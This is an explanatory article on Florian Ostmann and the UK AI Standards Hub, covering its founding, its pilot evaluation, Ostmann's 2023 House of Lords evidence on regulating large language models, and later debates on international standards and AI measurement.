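# Florian Ostmann and the people who have run the UK AI Standards Hub

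## How the Hub began and who built it, 2021 to 2023

The UK AI Standards Hub helps people find, use and influence technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in October 2022 with government money and three partners: the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and AI; the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body; and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute. Florian Ostmann, a political philosopher by training, led the Turing's work on the Hub and later moved to the London School of Economics (LSE).

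### Standards and the checks that rest on them

A standard is a document that sets out requirements or good practice agreed by consensus among a group of interested parties. Following one is usually voluntary, unless a law or contract relies on it. When the Hub opened, Ostmann told Tech Monitor that standards cover everything "from paper and plugs to WiFi and GIFs".

BSI has around 1,200 committees that write standards. Scott Steedman, its Director-General for standards, told a parliamentary group in 2022 that consumers, industry, academics and regulators all sit on them, according to the Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022). A committee drafts a text, the standards body opens it to public comment, and the committee works through the comments until it reaches consensus. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and the usual test is whether any important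 group still objects on a point of substance. BSI also represents the UK in the European standards bodies and in two global ones, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI tool that marks possible tumours on scans, and the developer says the tool meets a standard. The hospital can take the developer's word or ask for certification, which is written confirmation from an independent firm. But then the hospital has to trust the certifier. To address this, according to the AI Standards Hub's website, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which later joined the Hub's partners, assesses whether certifiers and testers are competent, a process called accreditation.

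All of this depends on metrology, the science of measurement. If the tool found 90 of the 100 tumours in a test set, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, and it might do worse on another hospital's scanners. Without an agreed way to measure performance and state the uncertainty, the people writing the standard can't set a firm threshold and the certifier has little to check. The standard's scope also matters, because a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI, would cover the developer's procedures but give the hospital little evidence of whether the tool finds tumours.

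### From strategy to launch

In its ten-year *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, the government set out plans for a standards hub. It also wanted to explore a toolkit to help people engage with standards work, which the AI Standards Hub later took on the job of delivering. On 12 January 2022 the digital department, DCMS, announced a pilot of the Hub in *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The technology minister, Chris Philp, confirmed that the Turing would lead it, with support from BSI and NPL. "We want the UK to lead the world in developing AI standards," he said. Officials also tied the project to investment and employment after the UK left the European Union, so the Hub had both an industrial and an ethical purpose from the start.

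Two months later, Steedman described a more modest role to the parliamentary group. He said the Hub would help people see where standards were already under development and coordinate the UK's voice there, and that it was "not to develop new standards". In the rapporteur's summary of the same meeting, the wording is "not just to develop new standards", which implies that the Hub would also develop them. Steedman's version matches what the partners went on to build.

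The partners began by asking potential users what they wanted. The AI Standards Hub describes six roundtables with established AI developers, large companies buying AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and experts already working with standards bodies. The partners also surveyed more than 300 people. Every group consulted rated the importance of standards higher than the amount of thought it had given them so far, and most people had very little experience of standards work. The partners took this as a clear need for the Hub. It is some evidence of a need, but the people surveyed were already interested in the subject, and there would probably be a similar gap for many topics people consider important.

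The Hub launched on 12 October 2022 at Kings Place in London. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, the independent review of the pilot (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), reports that 108 people attended in person and 916 online. Damian Collins, by then the technology minister, told guests that standards would lead to a thriving industry of assurance firms, which check AI systems against stated criteria and report what they find. He thought the industry could be worth billions of pounds a year.

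The partners organised the Hub's work along four lines:

- The observatory is a set of searchable databases of AI standards, policies and related laws, with nearly 300 standards at launch and 354 a year later.
- The community work consists of online forums, workshops and other events where people can meet and comment on draft standards.
- The training covers how committees write standards and how organisations can use them, through e-learning modules and live sessions.
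- The research looks at gaps in existing standards and at how standards relate to regulation and other ways of governing AI.

The Turing coordinated the partnership, dealt with the government on its behalf, and contributed its research on how AI affects society. BSI knew how standards are made and could point users to drafts open for comment, while NPL worked on how to measure confidence in an AI system. The government provided about £1.3 million for the pilot, and the partners contributed in kind. In early 2023, responsibility for the Hub within government passed from DCMS to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

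### The founders

Ostmann came to standards from public policy. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' profile, *Florian Ostmann*, lists a doctorate in political philosophy from University College London and a master's in public policy from Harvard. Before the Turing he worked at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, and for the Pan American Health Organization. He also consulted on self-driving vehicle policy, social impact measurement and responsible investing. He had some contact with standards as a member of the law committee of an ethics initiative at the IEEE, an engineers' association that develops them.

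At the Turing, Ostmann led the policy theme of the public policy programme, and two of his projects there came out within days of each other in June 2021. The first was a report commissioned by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. It grew out of a partnership that the FCA had announced in July 2019 (*AI in Financial Services*, 2021, on the blog Technology's Legal Edge). In the report, *AI in financial services*, Ostmann and Dorobantu (2021) set out the benefits and harms that AI could bring to customers and markets, but took no position for or against adoption. Much of their argument concerns transparency, by which they mean that the relevant people can get information about a system.

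Ostmann and Dorobantu distinguished two kinds of AI transparency. "System transparency" is access to the logic of the AI system itself, for instance which inputs drive a decision on a loan. "Process transparency" is access to information about how people designed, developed and deployed the system. A firm's staff may need either kind, and so may its customers and regulators. They tested their thinking in six workshops with industry representatives, and held that firms must be able to demonstrate responsible use as well as practise it. The need to demonstrate it leads fairly directly to standards, because firms need criteria that outsiders also accept.

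In the second project, *Data for investor action on modern slavery*, Ostmann, Harris and colleagues (2021) examined what investors would need to know to act on forced labour and similar abuses in the companies they own. The Modern Slavery and Human Rights Policy and Evidence Centre (Modern Slavery PEC), a publicly funded research body, commissioned the work from the Turing and the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law. Investors said they needed to know how significant the risk was at a given company and how well the company was managing it. The available data was scattered. Some covered only certain sectors, some was free text that was hard to compare, and commercial providers often charged for access. In the Modern Slavery PEC's press release (2021), Ostmann suggested that software for analysing language could help investors process large numbers of company disclosures. The team also compiled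 a catalogue of data sources, much as the Hub would later catalogue standards, which were similarly scattered.

In its report on the launch, Tech Monitor called Ostmann "one of the architects" of the Hub. According to the article, he said the Hub would help organisations understand the risks of particular AI systems, with shared procedures, metrics and performance criteria for managing them, and would help drive adoption of the technology. The procedures and metrics are actually in the standards, which other bodies write. He also argued that standards would be widely adopted only if many kinds of stakeholder took part, because AI has so many uses and raises such different ethical and financial concerns. He said he had seen "very strong support from industry" and from other groups.

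Sundeep Bhandari spoke for NPL, where he was strategy manager for the digital sector. AI was only part of his job, and he wrote in UKTIN's *Sundeep Bhandari*, a profile for a telecoms innovation network, that most of his work concerned digital infrastructure and future communications. More broadly, he worked on applying the practices of physical measurement to digital systems, above all traceability, the ability to follow a reading back through a chain of calibrations to a national reference. This is routine for weight, but nobody had a comparable reference for the fairness or robustness of an AI model. In NPL's (2022) statement accompanying the pilot announcement, Bhandari welcomed a project that joined up parts of the "National Quality Infrastructure", the UK's system of standards, measurement and accreditation, and spoke of the "often-invisible measurement standards" underneath.

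On 12 October 2023, exactly a year after the Hub's launch, Bhandari and Ostmann presented it in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting. According to the IGF's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), Ostmann spoke about the diversity of people in standards work, and Bhandari about the Hub's dealings with the OECD and with standards organisations in the United States and Canada. Sahar Danesh was due to speak for BSI, but her colleague Matilda Rhode spoke instead.

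Danesh was part of the AI Standards Hub's delivery team, according to a speaker profile from the Scottish AI Summit. The Hub's page of BSI staff calls her "a founding partner", though the founding partners were institutions. Neither profile describes which parts of the Hub she set up herself. At BSI she managed relations with the UK and devolved governments on digital policy, and she belonged to UK delegations at two telecoms standards bodies, ITU and ETSI. In a BSI essay, *The invisible thread*, she argued that sound governance frameworks can speed up the adoption of AI as well as build trust in it.

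Steedman was senior to all of them in the standards world. He ran BSI's work as the national standards body and, according to OpenUK's *Dr Scott Steedman*, sat on the boards of ISO, IEC and the European body CEN. On 14 March 2022 he gave evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers without the powers of a select committee. BSI was one of the group's sponsors. He wanted as little regulation as possible, aimed at preventing harm to the public or the environment. He argued that government and stakeholders should first agree on the outcome they want, then work out what the law has to require, what guidance can achieve and what industry can do on its own. Standards would sit in the middle. He cited nanotechnology as a precedent, where in his view standards had brought science into industry with little or no regulation.

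Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who also worked at the Turing, told the same meeting that regulation was necessary because self-regulation "clearly isn't working in a number of areas". He and Steedman both disliked the European Union's plan to regulate AI as a technology rather than by its uses. But Steedman's scheme depends on firms following good practice that the law doesn't require, and one favourable example is not enough to show that AI firms would.

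Steedman spoke publicly for BSI when the government announced the Hub's pilot and again at the launch, where he promoted ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that BSI intended to champion in the UK. His biography in the parliamentary record describes BSI as a key partner in the Hub but lists no post for him there. He is not listed on the Hub's page of BSI people either, though that page reflects a later line-up and is weak evidence about 2022. He was probably responsible for BSI as a partner organisation and argued for the Hub in public, while people such as Danesh did the work.

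### The pilot evaluation

DSIT commissioned Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy, to review the Hub's pilot, which ran from October 2022 to March 2023. DSIT had paid for the Hub, and it also gathered much of the evidence on it by surveying and interviewing participants. Twenty-nine people answered the survey, about 3% of the 869 who had opened accounts, and DSIT interviewed 16 participants. The consultants added a questionnaire for the Hub's partners and DSIT.

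Taylor and colleagues judged the pilot "extremely successful". They reported in their summary that nearly 70% of respondents agreed that the Hub was already supporting the UK AI community in influencing and engaging on standards. Of the 25 people who answered, 17 (68%) agreed, five were neutral and three disagreed. The consultants used a ten-point scale and counted all answers from 6 to 10 equally as positive. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of users, the true share could have been from about 48% to 83%.

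Other headline figures are just as uncertain. No more than 29 people took part in the survey, so the 82.4% who thought the Hub a good place to collaborate must be 14 out of 17. The consultants report that just under 67% agreed the Hub was giving the UK an internationally recognised voice in standards development, then give 56% for an identically worded statement, and only the higher figure appears in the summary. The survey had asked separately about influence on standards, markets and policy, so one of the two results is probably mislabelled.

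The consultants warned readers to treat the percentages with caution and noted that disengaged users were less likely to reply. The question also asked participants to guess at the Hub's effect on other people, a more serious problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. Most interviewees said they could not judge whether the Hub had changed the adoption of standards. The survey also could not show whether the Hub had changed the content of any standard.

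Visitors clicked through to BSI's draft standards 793 times during the pilot, but Taylor and colleagues don't report how many comments people then submitted or how many committees accepted. The Hub's forum for regulators is stronger evidence that the Hub was useful. Regulators had told the partners that they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. The forum then grew from 21 participants to 71 participants from 25 regulatory bodies. Officials with little time kept coming, which suggests that they found the forum useful but doesn't show what they did with it afterwards.

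The evaluation's criticisms are mostly practical. Civil society took little part, and interest was concentrated around London. Discussions seldom led to joint projects, and legal agreements with outside organisations were slow. Participants could not see much of what the Hub was doing abroad or inside government. Funding was also a concern. The partners said they could not set long-term goals with a six-month pilot and no certainty about what came next. They wanted DSIT to keep contributing, while DSIT wanted them to find other funders and take full ownership. The consultants recommended spending the next six months on a plan for the following two to three years, and told DSIT either to prepare a proper exit or to consider becoming a formal partner.

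In a review of its first year, the AI Standards Hub wrote that the evaluation had found it established as "a key initiative globally". That is stronger than what the consultants wrote. They called the Hub a valuable actor in the UK's AI ecosystem, and reported that interviewees thought it was too early to say it had consolidated its position as an international leader.

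## Ostmann's evidence to the House of Lords, October 2023

On 17 October 2023, five days after presenting the Hub in Kyoto, Ostmann gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee was studying what the UK should do about large language models over the next three years. These AI systems, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. The committee's transcript, *Large language models* (2023), lists two other witnesses on his panel: Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI and data affect society, and Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association with around 1,000 member companies. Most of the questions were about the government's plan for regulating AI.

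### The White Paper

The government had published that plan in March 2023 as a White Paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It wanted existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, to apply five shared principles in their own fields. The department restated the principles in its 2024 response to the consultation, under the same title: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (being able to challenge a decision and have it put right). The medicines regulator, for instance, would work out what fairness means for diagnostic software, and the FCA what it means for loan decisions.

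The UK has around 90 regulators, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). They could easily interpret five general principles in many different ways. The government therefore promised "central functions", teams that would assess risks across the economy, look out for new ones and help regulators apply the principles consistently. The principles would have no legal force at first, though the government asked for views on a duty requiring regulators to have "due regard" to them.

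### Existing regulators or a new one

Lord Kamall asked whether sector regulators would handle language models better than a single regulator covering every sector. Ostmann didn't accept the contrast, noting that the UK already has regulators that work across sectors, such as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. He understood the choice in the White Paper to be between relying on existing regulators and setting up something new.

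Ostmann broadly welcomed the government's preference for existing regulators, for two reasons. First, he said, much regulation already applies to AI, even if it wasn't written with AI in mind. A bank that misleads its customers breaks the same rules whether an employee or a language model wrote the message. Second, he said, risks depend on context. Using a language model to write poetry carries different risks from using one to recommend medical treatment, so a regulator that knows medicine may be best placed to design any new rules for medical uses.

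The argument from context is weaker for language models than for most earlier AI, because the same model can produce both poems and medical advice. If the model tends to invent facts, it will do so in both. Knowing the context helps a regulator judge how much harm the fault could do, but fixing it may require someone with authority over the developer.

Ostmann raised a related difficulty with technology-neutral regulation, which specifies the outcome consumers should get and leaves firms to choose their tools. Much of UK regulation works this way, and he gave the FCA's rules and the CMA's work on fake customer reviews as examples. Nobody has to rewrite such rules for each new technology, but a regulator may need to know how a system works, and how its developer built it, to judge whether a firm has done enough. Regulators often can't find this out for language models. Ostmann thought this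 made the central functions more important, and that regulators might need common measures to make developers more transparent.

### What regulators lacked

Ostmann agreed with the other witnesses that the government's approach was "demanding in its conditions for success". Regulators needed money and expertise, and their legal powers differed a great deal. Only some can write their own rules. The four large regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum are among those well placed to demand information from companies, while others have little power to do so. Some have to go to court to enforce anything, which slows them down. Someone also had to map the risks and check that a body was responsible for each, so that two regulators didn't police the same risk and no risk went unaddressed because each body assumed it was somebody else's job.

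Regulators had told the Turing that they found it very difficult to share information with each other, including the results of investigations. Ostmann thought legislation could fix this relatively easily. He may have been too optimistic, because companies tend to be less open with one regulator if they expect others to use what they disclose, and he did not say what the legislation should contain.

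He also wanted regulators to agree on what information they collect from companies and how companies report it. Many businesses use a language model only through an API, which lets them send it questions and get answers without seeing the model. He said it would be wasteful if every regulator had to "knock on companies' doors" with its own framework. He mentioned a proposal for developers to register their models in a central database, possibly run by government, and to report on the models' capabilities and on incidents.

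Some of this came from earlier work at the Turing. Ostmann co-wrote *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) for the government's Office for AI. The study, based on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes, found that many regulators were at an early stage with AI and that all faced similar obstacles, including gaps in skills, weak coordination and a shortage of resources. It proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, separate from the AI Standards Hub, which would train regulators' staff, map risks and gaps in regulation, and build shared tools. Regulators would join voluntarily.

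Ostmann cited the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* when the peers asked whether the central functions should be independent of ministers. Holden had said techUK's members wanted that, and Ostmann added that the regulators interviewed for the study had felt strongly about it too. The study's summary recommended housing the new body at a politically independent "centre of excellence in AI". The Turing fits that description rather well, so it had an interest in the recommendation. That is a reason for some caution about the proposed host, but much less about the finding that regulators lacked skills and money, which the committee later confirmed for itself.

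### The case for standards

Ostmann told the committee that good standards, and certificates based on them, would relieve regulators of much of their work. If an independent firm has checked a system against a suitable standard, the regulator can treat the certificate as a sign that the system is probably sound. The regulator can then spend its few experts' time on systems without a certificate, or on cases where something has gone wrong.

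However, to judge how useful the certificate is, the regulator has to find the standards relevant to its remit and decide whether meeting them would achieve what it wants. A standard on keeping records, for instance, might help the FCA investigate a bad answer to a customer but would do little to prevent one. Ostmann said that the field of AI standards was already very complex, and that helping regulators with these two tasks was part of the Hub's purpose.

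This is partly circular, because judging a standard takes the same expertise that many regulators lack. But assessing one standard is less work than inspecting hundreds of systems, and regulators can share the results. The bigger problem is that a certifier also needs to know how the developer built and tested the model, and has no legal power to demand this information. Developers might open their records if customers insisted on certificates, but Ostmann offered no evidence that they would.

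### The bank and its chatbot

Baroness Harding asked whether existing regulators could deal with the companies that build the models. Ostmann answered with the example of a financial firm whose customer service chatbot runs on something like ChatGPT, which another company has developed. To fill in the details, suppose the firm is a bank, and its chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can withdraw her savings early without a penalty. Three regulators might take an interest:

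- The FCA can act against the bank, which is inside its "perimeter", the set of firms it regulates. The developer will usually be outside it. The bank can't hand its responsibility to the developer, so it has to answer for what the chatbot told the customer.
- The ICO can look at the developer as well as the bank, but only where personal data is involved, for example if the developer had trained the model on people's private records.
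- The CMA can also investigate the developer, depending on the concern. It might do so if the developer were using its position in the market to shut out competitors.

Now suppose the chatbot got the answer wrong because the developer had hardly tested its model on financial questions. This raises no data protection or competition problem, so the ICO and the CMA have little basis to act. The FCA can penalise the bank, but the bank may have had no way of learning about the poor testing. No regulator can readily make the developer explain what happened or correct the model. Ostmann proposed, at a minimum, a transparency or reporting requirement. He pointed to the draft EU AI Act, under which developers would have to give businesses the information they need for their own checks.

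The bank would find it hard to refuse to buy from a developer that won't answer its questions, as companies do with many other suppliers, because only a few developers make the most capable models. Even large customers seem to have struggled to get answers. According to the Communications and Digital Committee, Zoë Webster of BT told the same inquiry that her company worried about being held accountable for models where "we have no idea what data it was trained on". If BT couldn't get this information by bargaining, a small firm has little chance.

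Ostmann also described problems that better information wouldn't solve. Regulators mostly oversee organisations, but anyone at home can use ChatGPT or download an open model. He said that dealing with people who misuse these tools would require other kinds of law. He returned to the limits of regulation on a panel in 2026. He thought labelling AI-generated material was important, though it is harder for text than for images or video, and he didn't know who in the UK would make sure it was done.

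### How far the other witnesses agreed

All three witnesses saw advantages in regulating AI close to where people use it and wanted a well-funded central function. They disagreed mainly about developers.

Birtwistle thought the big gap in the government's plan was regulators' lack of power over developers. A few regulators can look all the way up the supply chain. For example, he said the medicines regulator could tell a developer that its model must not discriminate when used in a medical device. But it couldn't require the same change for the model's other uses, so each regulator would be dealing with the same fault separately. There were also gaps among the users of AI, as no regulator covers recruitment or the government's own administration of tax and benefits.

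The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023, had made 18 recommendations on the coverage, capability and urgency of regulation. Birtwistle stressed the urgency, because rules are harder to introduce once the economy depends on a technology. He expected AI companies to make voluntary commitments at the government's AI Safety Summit two weeks later, and wanted these to eventually become the basis of a legal framework. He had not decided whether that required a new regulator.

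Holden said that many regulators already had sufficient powers over language models, even if they lacked the staff to use them. She wanted a central review of the new risks before anyone gave regulators more powers. Her example of existing powers was the ICO's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot, which Snap had built on OpenAI's technology. The case shows a regulator acting against a company that uses a model, which Ostmann and Birtwistle both accepted was possible, but it doesn't show that regulators could deal with the model's developer.

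Ostmann's position was between Birtwistle's and Holden's. He described much the same gap as Birtwistle but proposed a milder remedy, a reporting requirement. The bank could then find out that a model was poorly tested and choose another, but nobody could order the developer to fix it. Birtwistle wanted something closer to that power. Ostmann and Birtwistle had a better argument than Holden on whether there was a gap at all, and the government conceded six months later that there was.

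### What the committee took from the session

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses and receiving over 900 pages of written evidence. The committee's specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, who had told the parliamentary group in 2022 that self-regulation wasn't working. In its chapter on the White Paper, the committee credited Ostmann by name with one point, that the central coordination teams were needed to stop difficult issues falling between regulators' remits. It cited Birtwistle on the regulators' limited capacity to deal with developers, and quoted Holden in support of the UK following its own path on regulation.

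Several committee recommendations resemble what Ostmann had asked for. The committee wanted the main regulators to have standardised powers to gather information and audit AI systems, as well as meaningful sanctions. It called for guidance on issues outside any one regulator's remit. It also made accredited standards and common auditing methods an "immediate priority", and told the government to use public contracts to reward firms that met high standards. It mentioned the Hub as a forum for bringing standards together.

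It is hard to say how much Ostmann influenced this. Many witnesses had made similar points, and the passage on accredited standards cites written evidence from BSI, one of the Hub's partners, rather than his testimony. The committee went further than he had in asking for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and for a Law Commission review of who is liable when a model causes harm. But it opposed extensive legislation aimed only at language models because it thought the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great.

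The committee also wrote to ten regulators about their staff, and the replies are better evidence of uneven capacity than anything the witnesses said. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased systems, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. The government's central functions had 23 staff. When regulators appeared before the committee in November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, they didn't seem to know what was happening with the teams meant to coordinate them.

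### What the government did next

On 6 February 2024, four days after the committee's report, the government published its response to the White Paper consultation. The department announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills and tools, a review of gaps in their powers, and a steering committee to coordinate them. It also asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. These measures addressed some of Ostmann's concerns, but they came too soon after the report to be a response to it. That day Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the government was "doubling down on what we set out last year", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

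Ten million pounds is not much for this purpose, since it would come to about £110,000 each if shared equally among 90 regulators. Birtwistle had told the committee that regulators in fields such as aviation and medicines each receive something like tens of millions of pounds a year, and thought that was the right comparison for AI.

In its April reply to the committee, the government acknowledged that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks that arise during a model's development and that they can't fully understand or reduce (Donelan, 2024). It added that existing laws and powers can make it hard to hold developers to account. This is very close to Ostmann's chatbot example, but the government attributed the finding to its own work with regulators and legal experts, and there is no sign that his testimony prompted it. The government promised an update by the end of the year on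 new responsibilities for developers, and cited the Hub as one way of making standards more accessible to small businesses.

The government's AI Safety Institute had the expertise to examine developers' models, but Donelan wrote in a letter to the committee on 16 May 2024 that the institute "is not a regulator". By then the committee was complaining mainly about copyright and competition, as the House of Lords reported in *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to large language model report*.

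Labour won the general election that July. It planned its own bill, which would cover the most advanced models and make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding, according to *Part 1* (2026) of a guide to AI regulation by the law firm RPC. Ministers then put it off by at least a year in favour of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, as Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported. No bill appeared in 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that a range of existing rules already apply to AI, which was also Ostmann's starting point.

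The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 listed 37 bills. None would regulate AI further, as a later issue of Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted, though one would give a legal footing to "sandboxes", schemes that temporarily relax rules so that companies can test new products. On 1 June RPC wrote that the government had still not released a draft AI bill. Andy Burnham's government kept Narayan in charge of AI. Leca, writing for the consultancy College Green Group, said that the UK still relied on existing laws and specialist regulators.

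The government has acted on the parts of Ostmann's evidence that needed no new legislation. It set up central functions, though inside a ministry rather than independently of ministers, gave regulators some money and guidance, and kept supporting work on standards. Parliament has not passed an AI law requiring developers to disclose how they build and test their models, or giving regulators the standardised powers that the committee recommended. The bank would still have to answer to the FCA for its chatbot and depend largely on its contract with the developer to find out what had gone wrong.

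## What the Hub's researchers and partners argued about AI standards, 2023 to 2025

The government's White Paper gave regulators five broad principles for AI but did not specify what a company would have to do to meet them. The Hub's staff argued that technical standards could supply that detail. Ostmann set out his case at length in Kyoto in October 2023, at the Internet Governance Forum session where the Hub's three partners presented their work. In March 2024, he and his Turing colleague Christopher Thomas wrote an article for UNESCO on the uses of standards, *Enabling AI Governance and Innovation through Standards*.

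### From principles to requirements

If a regulator tells an employer that its recruitment software must be "fair", a standard could specify which groups of applicants to compare, how to compare them and what records to keep. According to the IGF's transcript, Ostmann said in Kyoto that standards provide the detail needed to make a principle meaningful in a given field, and that they can also fill gaps where no regulation exists. Recruitment is one such gap, as Birtwistle told the Lords a few days later.

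Matilda Rhode, who led BSI's work on AI and cyber security, explained why companies might follow voluntary standards. The large AI developers had been writing their own internal codes of practice, each slightly different. A shared standard could let customers compare suppliers and help a supplier reassure many customers at once. Standards can also help a company enter new markets, and in some sectors, such as medical devices, they lead into regulation.

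Rhode told the audience that ISO was about to publish its first AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC had already published a standard defining AI terms in 2022, but 42001 was more significant commercially because companies can get a certificate for it.

Ostmann had a small research team at the Turing. Arcangelo Leone De Castris helped organise the Kyoto session and was its rapporteur. The AI Standards Hub's staff page says he supported the Hub's development while leading the Turing's AI governance work for BridgeAI, a publicly funded programme that helps businesses adopt AI. Uzma Chaudhry also supported the Hub and researched regulation, standards and the governance of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products are built. Rosamund Powell contributed to the Turing's public policy research before moving to CETaS, the institute's centre for technology and security.

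### Who gets to write the standards

Anyone with an interest can in principle take part in standards work, but Ostmann acknowledged in Kyoto that industry has a stronger voice than civil society, and large companies a stronger voice than small ones. He argued, as he had at the Hub's launch, that all these groups needed to take part. Rhode asked whether anyone in the room had ever been involved in developing a standard, and nobody had.

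Ostmann said that the Hub's consultations before its launch had identified four obstacles:

- People couldn't easily find out which standards existed or were on the way, or which of them mattered to their own work.
- They lacked the skills to take part. They needed to understand committee procedure, and also to know what good practice in AI looks like.
- They had trouble persuading their employers that the work was worth the time it takes.
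- There were so many AI standards that people wanted guidance on which were most important and which were missing.

The Hub designed its four lines of work around these obstacles. Its observatory helps with the first, its training with the second and its research with the fourth. The third is harder for it to address, because a workshop doesn't give a charity more staff. Other governments have tried paying for people to take part. Aurelie Jacquet, who chaired Australia's national committee on AI standards, told the session that her government helped volunteers from non-profits and small businesses travel to ISO meetings.

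The shortage extends to government. Nikita Bhangu, head of digital standards policy at DSIT, said her department had only a very small technical team. She also pointed out that most British technology companies are small or medium-sized and often have no standards specialist.

Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, co-chaired a similar initiative in Canada. She said the organisers had tried to hear from everyone, and officials then struggled to process what they heard. She suggested first deciding what kind of standard is under discussion, then working out who needs to be there. This seems a better use of scarce time than a general invitation, though whoever defines the topic gains some power over who counts as affected. Casovan was aware of the risk of leaving people out, and said Canada was making a particular effort to include Indigenous groups.

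Holly Hamblett of Consumers International, a federation of around 200 consumer groups, was the Hub's warmest supporter in the audience. Many of the federation's members handle complaints and test products, so they have evidence of how technology fails in ordinary use. She said committees tend to consider consumers last, and that the Hub could give members a kind of training the federation didn't offer.

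The coordinator of the forum's coalition on internet standards observed that everyone on the panel was talking about standards bodies that governments recognise, such as ISO. Engineers also write standards through groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but his coalition had found that governments almost never adopt these in policy. He feared that AI would end up with two separate sets of standards. Ostmann agreed that the point was important and said that the Hub wanted to make those connections. The Hub's own write-up of the session, *Unlocking the potential of AI standards through multi-stakeholder collaboration* (Alania, 2023), leaves this exchange out.

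By 2025 the Hub was still describing much the same problem. The Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), a project summary for that year's AI Action Summit in Paris, calls the landscape of AI standards "difficult to navigate". It asks for more participation from civil society, more human rights expertise and perspectives from all parts of the world, which is a broader ambition than helping British organisations to take part.

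### Agreement between countries

A company that sells an AI product in several countries would like to test it only once. Sundeep Bhandari of NPL told the Kyoto session that countries faced the same problems but were at different stages in dealing with them, and that every region was short of skills and people. He proposed that national standards bodies, national measurement institutes and academics do joint research and develop shared resources. The measurement institutes could already cooperate through the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty.

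Wan Sie Lee, a director at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, said her officials had compared Singapore's AI guidelines in detail with the risk framework from NIST, the American standards and measurement institute. They found a lot of overlap, so a company operating in both countries could see where one set of practices would satisfy both. Singapore had also released its testing toolkit, AI Verify, as open-source software. The toolkit tests AI systems for fairness, explainability and robustness, the qualities Lee's team thought people could test at that stage.

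Lee wanted to avoid fragmented standards and regulations. Jacquet was more relaxed about countries taking different approaches, because she thought standards exist to make those approaches work together. The two positions are compatible as long as countries differ mainly in wording or procedure, but they conflict when one country's law forbids what another's allows.

MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group convened a panel of experts on responsible AI that included Ostmann. In 2024 they asked the panel whether codes and standards were aligned well enough internationally for global companies to put responsible AI into practice. 72% disagreed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*, or 26 people if 36 answered, as the percentages suggest. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that standards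 bodies had no common language, and worried that organisations would pick whichever standards they liked. Amit Shah of the software company Instalily.ai strongly agreed that there was enough alignment, because global companies deal with complicated rules all the time. Shah has a point about large firms, but the small ones that Bhangu described can't afford the same compliance staff.

The Hub's practical contribution here was to share its catalogue. In *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, Khullar, a research assistant at the Turing, announced that the Hub would supply AI standards to the OECD's collection of tools for trustworthy AI. Khullar argued that standards help countries cooperate by giving them a common framework. A shared catalogue helps people find standards but can't resolve conflicts between them. In 2025 the government was still calling for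 standards bodies to coordinate better. In ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, DSIT's Paul Gaskell said the UK wanted to avoid duplication and fragmentation, and cited the Hub as a sign of its commitment.

### What measurement can add

Bhandari had asked in Kyoto how anyone would measure an AI system's trustworthiness with a number. His employer, the National Physical Laboratory, addressed the question at greater length in a position paper from around 2025, *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It argues that measurement institutes can help people decide how far to trust an AI system, mainly through their expertise in uncertainty and data quality.

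Suppose a smartwatch uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. The sensor's reading is slightly off, the model makes its own errors, and the wearer sees only the answer. A metrologist would work out how much the model's answer could change within the sensor's known range of error, then add the uncertainty from training the model on a limited number of patients. The watch could then show how likely its answer is to be right, and a doctor could use that to decide whether to order a proper test. NPL has worked on a European project about uncertainty in wearable devices, and on others about heart traces, mammograms and classifying pollen.

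For data quality, the paper proposes that measurement institutes provide standard datasets, built from calibrated measurements, on which companies could test their systems. Two mammogram tools, for example, would be much easier to compare if their developers tested them on the same images, with known diagnoses and documented scanners, instead of each using its own. The paper suggests that such datasets could also reveal bias, such as a tool missing more tumours in one group of women than in another.

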